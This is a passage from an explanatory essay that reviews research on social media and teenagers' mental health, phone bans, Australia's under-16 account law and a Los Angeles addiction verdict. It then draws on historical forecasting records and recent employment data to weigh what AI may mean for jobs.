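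Studies with weaker designs have also attracted much attention. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* followed Americans aged 18 to 24 who could choose whether to take a week off social media. Those who did felt better, but the study had no random assignment. They also spent slightly more time on their phones that week, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). In 2026 the British government tried restrictions on teenagers at home, including a limit of 15 minutes of social media a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) reports interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds about the restrictions, which can show how families coped but not how much anyone's mental health changed.

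### The dispute over teenagers

American teenagers' mental health has deteriorated since about 2012, with more of them reporting depression and more harming themselves. Suicides began rising earlier, around 2008. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames smartphones, social media and parents who no longer let children play unsupervised. He and Zach Rausch restated the case in the 2026 World Happiness Report. They wrote that countries "ran a giant uncontrolled experiment on their own children" and, according to NYU Stern, Haidt's business school, called for an end to it.

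The timing supports Haidt, since teenagers' distress rose in several rich countries soon after most of them got smartphones. Surveys of girls who use social media heavily also support him. Yvonne Kelly and colleagues (2018) found that nearly 40 per cent of British 14-year-old girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media had symptoms of depression, compared with about 12 per cent of light users.

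He also argues that a teenager who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with her friends, so she stays even if they would all prefer it gone. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for this among American college students. The average student wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid about $28 for everyone to give it up together.

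Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in Nature in 2024 and rejected its main claim. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. Where a link does appear, she thinks unhappy teenagers may be turning to social media, rather than social media making them unhappy. She also cited a study of 72 countries that found no consistent connection between the spread of Facebook and people's well-being.

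In 2019, Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski published the number that the critics quote most. They analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a link with well-being. Researchers in Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and reported in 2026 that heavier social media use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later.

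Kelly's figure and Orben's can both be accurate. Orben and Przybylski averaged over boys and girls, and over television, games and social media, while the difference among girls is largest between light users and the fairly small group of heaviest users. Neither figure shows whether the depression or the hours online came first. In 2022 Orben and colleagues found that British girls of 11 to 13 and boys of 14 and 15 who used social media more than usual were less satisfied with life a year later.

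Felton (2026) explains in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* why trials of quitting social media don't settle whether Haidt is right. Haidt's claim is about children who join social media young, use it for years, and live among others who do the same. A trial takes one long-standing user off for a few weeks. If she spent two years learning to compare herself with influencers, three weeks away may not undo the habit. Her friends still make plans online and pass on what they have seen there, and her school still assumes that she is on it. An effect that reaches every teenager, including those who never open an account, would not appear as a difference between those who quit and those who didn't.

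Haidt and Rausch commented on Felton's drafts, but he does not endorse their whole case, and his argument is sound. But it also means that Haidt can't use encouraging trial results to prove his claim if small ones can't refute it. The college study comes closest to what Felton wants, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. Its effect was about the same size as the one Allcott and colleagues found in 2018 by taking individuals off Facebook. This is weak evidence against a large hidden effect on groups, though students in 2005 were adults using a much simpler site.

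Nobody has yet run such a test on children. Allcott and colleagues recruited only adults. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* notes that Haidt and Rausch call the evidence on the main cause of the decline mixed. It adds that whether social media are safe for teenagers is a separate question from whether they changed the national averages. A site can put some children in touch with blackmailers or drug dealers without changing the average score on a depression survey. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, in the north of England, that assigns whole school year groups to limit their social media use together, with first results due in 2027.

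### Why research starts again with each medium

Orben also tried to explain why scientists give such slow answers, in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Few people now worry about children and radio, but psychologists never agreed that Preston was wrong. They moved on to television, then video games, then social media.

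Orben describes a four-step cycle. A new technology spreads among the young and adults become alarmed. Politicians, who want to be seen to act, ask scientists for evidence. The scientists start from nothing, because earlier research on particular devices left no theory of how media affect children that they could apply to a new device. They ask basic questions again, such as whether heavy users are unhappier, and answer them with quick surveys that can't separate cause from effect. Before better studies arrive, a newer technology takes over the public's attention and the funding, and the alarm begins again.

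As a technology spreads, researchers also run out of non-users to compare with users. Kraut and colleagues lost their control group in six months because nearly everyone in it went online. By the time researchers have designed a careful study of teenagers and social media, hardly any teenagers are without it.

Orben's account fits economists less well than psychologists. Economists used the same method, difference-in-differences, to study television and then Facebook, and they have become quicker. Gentzkow and Shapiro published their study of television more than sixty years after American commercial broadcasting began, while Braghieri and colleagues published theirs eighteen years after Facebook launched. That was still too late for the students of 2004, who were by then approaching forty.

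Orben's cycle explains why nobody knows in time whether the alarm over a new technology is justified. People sometimes use it to argue that the alarm over social media must be unfounded, like the alarm over radio, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Some of the old alarms turned out to be partly right, as Gentzkow's figures on television and voting suggest.

### Phones in schools

Some governments have already restricted phones in schools. France banned them in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, and by 2026 more than half of American states had passed laws or rules to limit them in class.

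The effect of school phone restrictions on mental health looks small so far. According to AAFP's *Smartphones, Social Media, and Adolescent Health Outcomes* (2026), a summary for American family doctors, pupils at strict schools compensated by using their phones more after school and at weekends, and their mental well-being was no better. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found no difference in well-being. Schools that choose strict rules may already have had worse problems, which would hide a benefit. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson (2024) followed schools before and after they banned phones, and found that girls saw psychologists less often afterwards and that bullying fell.

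The evidence that phone bans improve marks is somewhat better. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) found that test scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after schools in four English cities banned phones, and by twice that for the weakest pupils. Researchers who repeated the study in Sweden found no effect. In a large Florida school district, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, particularly for Black pupils, and that test scores improved in the second. A ban can help pupils learn even if it doesn't improve their mood, and that was reason enough for schools to try one.

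### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further, and since 10 December 2025 has required the largest platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and X, to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The law fines companies that don't comply up to 49.5 million Australian dollars and does not penalise children or their parents. The ban addresses the problem that Bursztyn and colleagues measured, since a child whose friends have all left has less reason to stay.

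The companies closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to the regulator eSafety's statement *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been spare or abandoned. The companies had blocked another 300,000 by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

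The regulator has also begun a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families, with Stanford University as its main academic partner. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) compares surveys taken just before the law took effect and three months after. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had hoped to see more children playing outside, but the survey found "little to no change" in what they did offline, according to Internet Retailing.

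Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales got similar results from a smaller group. They followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still on the restricted platforms after three months. Between 15 and 19 per cent used a fake account, and up to 29 per cent used someone else's. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, often just a question about how old they were, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

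None of this tests whether children are better off without social media, because four in five had stayed on it and Haidt's argument depends on nearly all of them leaving together. The surveys also have no comparison country, and they began near the start of the summer holidays and ended in term time, when children's habits differ anyway. The law may work better with stronger checks. *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the government compared the law to the minimum drinking age, which many teenagers evade without making it pointless. The government plans to double the maximum fine, and the regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have begun moving towards similar laws without waiting for the two-year results.

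### The Los Angeles verdict

American parents and their children have gone to court instead. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so their lawyers attack the design of the services. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It found that Meta and Google had harmed her by designing their services to be addictive.

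In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but thousands of similar claims are waiting, and settling them all could cost enough to make the companies change how their services work.

A jury has to decide whether a product harmed one person, on the evidence about her. The verdict therefore does not settle whether social media caused the national rise in depression, as Haidt argues and Odgers doubts. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July 2026, but a reversal would not settle that question either.

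## What the record can and cannot say about artificial intelligence

People now have most of the old fears about artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many have predicted that artificial intelligence will cause mass unemployment. Others reply that people said the same about the power loom, the electric motor and the computer, and were wrong each time. Knowing how often past predictions about technology were correct helps in judging that reply.

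### How well past forecasts did

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical knowledge helped forecasters slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Forecasters who expected things to stay the same did no better than those who expected change.

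Wise's finding about experts fits poorly with Pool's work on the telephone, but some of the best forecasters Pool studied ran telephone companies and could build what they had forecast.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener made a famous list of a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each prediction, and they judged about 45 accurate. They gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

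Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of between about 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought everything on the main list likelier. He also warns that the score is hard to interpret, because many of the forecasts were vague and nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred. There is therefore no way to tell whether 45 was a good result for the time.

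The judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, but fewer than about half of those in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue.

AI depends on the same kind of trend, so Albright's result is a reason to take forecasts of its abilities fairly seriously. Wise's result is a reason to be more doubtful about forecasts of its effects on people. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that computers would fill offices, but Jeremy Rifkin wrongly predicted that computers would leave most people without work.

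### The argument from past errors

Mokyr and colleagues argue carefully that mass unemployment will not come this time either. They explain why earlier predictions failed instead of just counting the failures. The machines of the Industrial Revolution could replace only some of the things people do, so people did the rest and moved into new jobs that economists had overlooked. They write that if someone as brilliant as Ricardo could be so wrong about machinery, modern economists should hesitate to predict the end of work.

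They expect the same forces to keep operating. Time, at least, will always be scarce, and people will keep the work in which machines have the smallest advantage over them. So they call permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely.

People who repeat their conclusion often leave out its limits. They expect a painful transition for some workers, and think governments may have to supplement some people's wages and provide more food, housing, education and health care. They also concede that early machines could not reason, read or make quick decisions. They wrote in 2015 that if AI and robots learned to do these things, it was "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". Their short version for LSE repeats the warning about painful transitions but ends on the "largely failed predictions" of the past two centuries.

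### Did the fears fail?

Of the past fears about job loss, only the largest, that machines would cause mass unemployment across the whole economy, proved wrong. Handloom weavers, cinema musicians, older telephone operators and travel agents all lost work to machines, much as people had expected. An optimist can fairly reply that the argument concerns the whole economy rather than particular trades, but then its conclusion applies only to the whole economy too. That conclusion may be reassuring about total employment, but it gives a translator no reason to think that translation will survive as a job.

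Machines also reduced work in a way that people welcomed, by shortening working hours. According to figures that Mokyr and colleagues cite, employees in the industrialised West worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and about 1,500 in 1998. The more recent reduction has been uneven. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one. Some of the less educated had more leisure because they could not find enough work.

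Critics of the optimists point out that people remember foolish predictions and forget sound ones. Clifford Stoll's remark that no online database would replace the daily newspaper still circulates because it is funny, but hardly anyone quotes his doubt that home working would replace offices, which held up for 25 years. People don't collect the 1888 warnings that badly insulated wires would kill either, because the wires did kill people and New York moved them underground. This is a good reason to distrust any collection of quotations as a measure of how often critics are wrong. But the optimists can support their point about total employment with censuses instead of quotations.

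As the buried wires show, some harms did not happen, or stopped happening, because people feared them, and it would be a mistake to count those as false alarms. This is clearer for electrocution than for jobs. Strikes and limits on machinery in the 1920s and 1930s saved few jobs, but fear of unemployment helped bring in unemployment insurance, and nobody knows how the economy would have recovered if governments had done nothing. Optimists can point to the Industrial Revolution, when displaced workers got very little help from government and their children found work anyway.

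Recovery also took longest in that case. By many estimates, British pay took more than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Factory wages rose in the early nineteenth century, but the real incomes of most home workers and independent craftsmen fell. One review cited by Mokyr and colleagues concludes that workers earned the modest gains before 1850 through longer hours of harder and more dangerous work.

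Optimists are right that the worst of it lasted one generation and that later adjustments were quicker. Young women in American towns had found other jobs within about a decade after the dial telephone arrived. But a weaver who was 40 in 1815 did not live to benefit from the recovery, and many operators over 25 never worked again after their exchange converted to dial.

There are also few cases to learn from. Economies have absorbed at most three earlier general-purpose technologies of this scale: steam, electricity and computing. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a short run of successes, gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n successes and no failures. After three successes, that is four in five, which leaves a one in five chance of failure. But the formula applies only if we know nothing about the cases except their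 results, and we know much more, including what each machine could do.

### The horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines did make unnecessary. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned that machines could make human labour less important and then replace it, as tractors had done with farm horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

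Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a 2015 reply to Mokyr and colleagues, uses horses to test the standard economic argument that the money a machine saves creates work elsewhere. In 1915, the same reasoning would have shown that horses would always have enough work to cover the cost of their feed. But farmers and carters stopped keeping them when an additional horse was no longer worth the cost of its food and care. According to the paper, people escaped this because every earlier machine needed a human brain to control it, but AI now competes with the brain.

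Horses had also done well alongside machines for most of a century. Railways increased the demand for horses, because they carted the extra goods to and from the station. Their success ended once engineers could build an engine small enough to use in a field or a delivery van.

One reply is that people, unlike horses, can learn new trades. Doing so worked for the weavers' children, but it will work less well if AI can learn the new trades as fast as people do.

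Another reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that output is highest when each worker does the job in which he is least outmatched. Suppose a machine can draft 10 contracts or answer 20 letters an hour, and a clerk can draft one contract or answer 10 letters. The machine is ten times as fast as the clerk at contracts but only twice as fast at letters. As long as machines are scarce, an employer gets the most done by putting them on contracts and the clerk on letters, so the clerk still has a job.

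The principle does not guarantee what the job will pay. If the employer can hire another machine for $4 an hour and it answers 20 letters in that time, each letter costs 20 cents. Nobody will then pay a clerk who answers ten letters an hour more than $2 an hour. Roughly the same thing happened to horses. They could still do some jobs in 1960, but few of those jobs were worth the cost of keeping a horse.

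The best reply to the comparison between workers and the horses that tractors replaced is that people can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines. They can also tax the owners of machines and share out the proceeds, as Mokyr and colleagues suggest they may need to. That could prevent poverty even if wages fell a long way, but only if voters insisted on it, and it would not bring back the lost jobs.

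### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems can now do much of what Mokyr and colleagues listed in 2015 as beyond the machines of the Industrial Revolution. The best models work as agents that can take a goal, plan the steps, run programs and check the results. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some long-standing problems in mathematics.

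AI has improved quickly even by the standards of computing. Its score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*).

AI does less well on open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on those with a verifiable result. When they had leading AI agents write research papers about AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Much paid work is open-ended, and much of the rest requires someone to be physically present, so a model that can prove a theorem may still be unable to do most of a nurse's or a manager's job.

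### How AI differs from the dial telephone

Feigenbaum and Gross, who studied telephone operators, saw limits to the comparison with AI. The dial was meant only to replace operators, whereas AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. The dial also affected a smaller share of all jobs than AI may. But in 2024 they doubted that any single use of AI would affect a group as large as the operators, who made up about the same share of working women as cashiers or customer service workers make up of all American workers today.

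That may still be right about any one occupation, but AI affects many occupations at once. An operator who lost her job to dial telephones in 1930 could look for office work that dialing did not affect, but a customer service worker who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI is already doing that work too.

Feigenbaum and Gross also thought that AI would affect workers more gradually than the dial telephone had. A telephone company eliminated most of a town's operator jobs overnight, but they expected most automation today to take longer, giving young people time to choose other careers. However, the dial took almost sixty years to spread across the United States, and in the meantime an operator could move to a town that still had a switchboard. ChatGPT became available in every American town on the same day, and within a few years the share of workers using generative AI was approaching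 half. Employers may take longer to reorganise work around it, as the slow spread of electric motors suggests.

The difference in timing also affects what economists can learn. No town is without AI, so they cannot compare towns as they did for the dial. They have to compare occupations instead, and occupations differ in many other ways.

The hardest question is where new work would come from. Many young women who might have become telephone operators became typists and secretaries instead, but such office work is now among the most exposed to AI. The next generation's new jobs would therefore have to be largely in other fields, perhaps care, skilled manual work or occupations that do not exist yet. Nobody can predict which, but nineteenth-century economists could not have predicted the job of telephone operator either.

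### Young workers since 2022

The first signs of an effect on jobs are among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of American firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations where a model could do the largest share of the work. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

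However, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell from an index of 100 to 89. If it had grown as it did in the other occupations, it would have reached 110. This 19 per cent gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and pay had hardly adjusted.

French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring, using official records of hires and departures. They reported it in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. The table shows both results.

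| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 |
| Measure | Number employed | Hires on permanent contracts |
| More exposed occupations | −11% | −28% |
| Less exposed occupations | +10% | −7.5% |

The French gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists. It also reports that young people became less likely to leave permanent jobs, with departures falling by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Firms that lose fewer people need to hire fewer replacements, so much of the fall in hiring may have left the number of jobs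 unchanged. That fits another French finding, that firms using AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

These comparisons between occupations can't show how much of the difference AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the American study, called its diagnosis flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several weaknesses in their own study. Exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic. The gap narrows when they allow for workers' education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records, which overrepresent large firms.

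They also give evidence against some rival explanations. If higher interest rates had caused the gap, it should have stopped growing after rates peaked, but it kept widening until mid-2026. It also persisted when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce that difference.

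Other research has reached similar conclusions. ProMarket summarises a study by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, who found little evidence of fewer jobs in total but did find slower hiring of the youngest workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports similar effects on hiring in Britain. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, still calls the net effect on the whole economy uncertain. The evidence so far suggests that AI has made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, though by how much is unclear.

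The dial had nearly the opposite effect. Telephone companies dismissed women who were already operators, while young women who would once have become operators found other work. With AI, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, and newcomers have had trouble getting hired. The important question is whether these newcomers are also finding other jobs. In the American sample, they nearly had by June 2026. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 per cent lower than in November 2022, though it had grown in every older group. Junior jobs are also where people learn to do senior ones, so a firm that stops hiring beginners may run short of experienced staff in ten years.

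### Slow institutions or fast machines

People who take AI seriously disagree most about speed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI a normal technology in the sense that electricity and the internet were, meaning that it could transform society without being a separate, uncontrollable species. With Rishi Bommasani, they now add that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how quickly AI transforms society. AI may find new drugs quickly, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators find a safe way to speed them up. Kapoor and colleagues want such reforms, and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

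American factories took more than thirty years to get most of their power from electric motors, which supports the view that AI will spread slowly. However, factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit, while a firm can start using an AI model in an afternoon. The firm still has to decide whom to trust with what, and who is responsible for mistakes.

Other forecasters expect AI to move much faster than institutions can. Some think it will match experts at nearly all tasks within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many heads of AI companies predict a century's worth of progress in that time, and that many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. If AI improves the research that produces better AI, progress could accelerate, and the trends of the past few years would then underestimate it.

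Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are the type that did best in Albright's study. But AI forecasters expect progress to speed up, whereas Kahn and Wiener's forecasts only needed existing trends to continue. Even if AI forecasters are right about what the machines will do, they could be wrong about jobs, as many people in Wise's study were wrong about the effects of technology.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a pseudonymous blog post, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, only better. If so, there will be almost by definition no jobs left for people. The post also suggests how AI could get there. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI cannot yet do, and then train the next model on the recordings.

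Even if AI became better than people at some jobs, comparative advantage, the law, and customers who prefer to deal with a person could preserve those jobs. The historical record is least useful for judging the effects of a machine that could do everything people do, since no earlier machine came close. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests as models improve, which should show whether AI is catching up on the tasks it still does badly.
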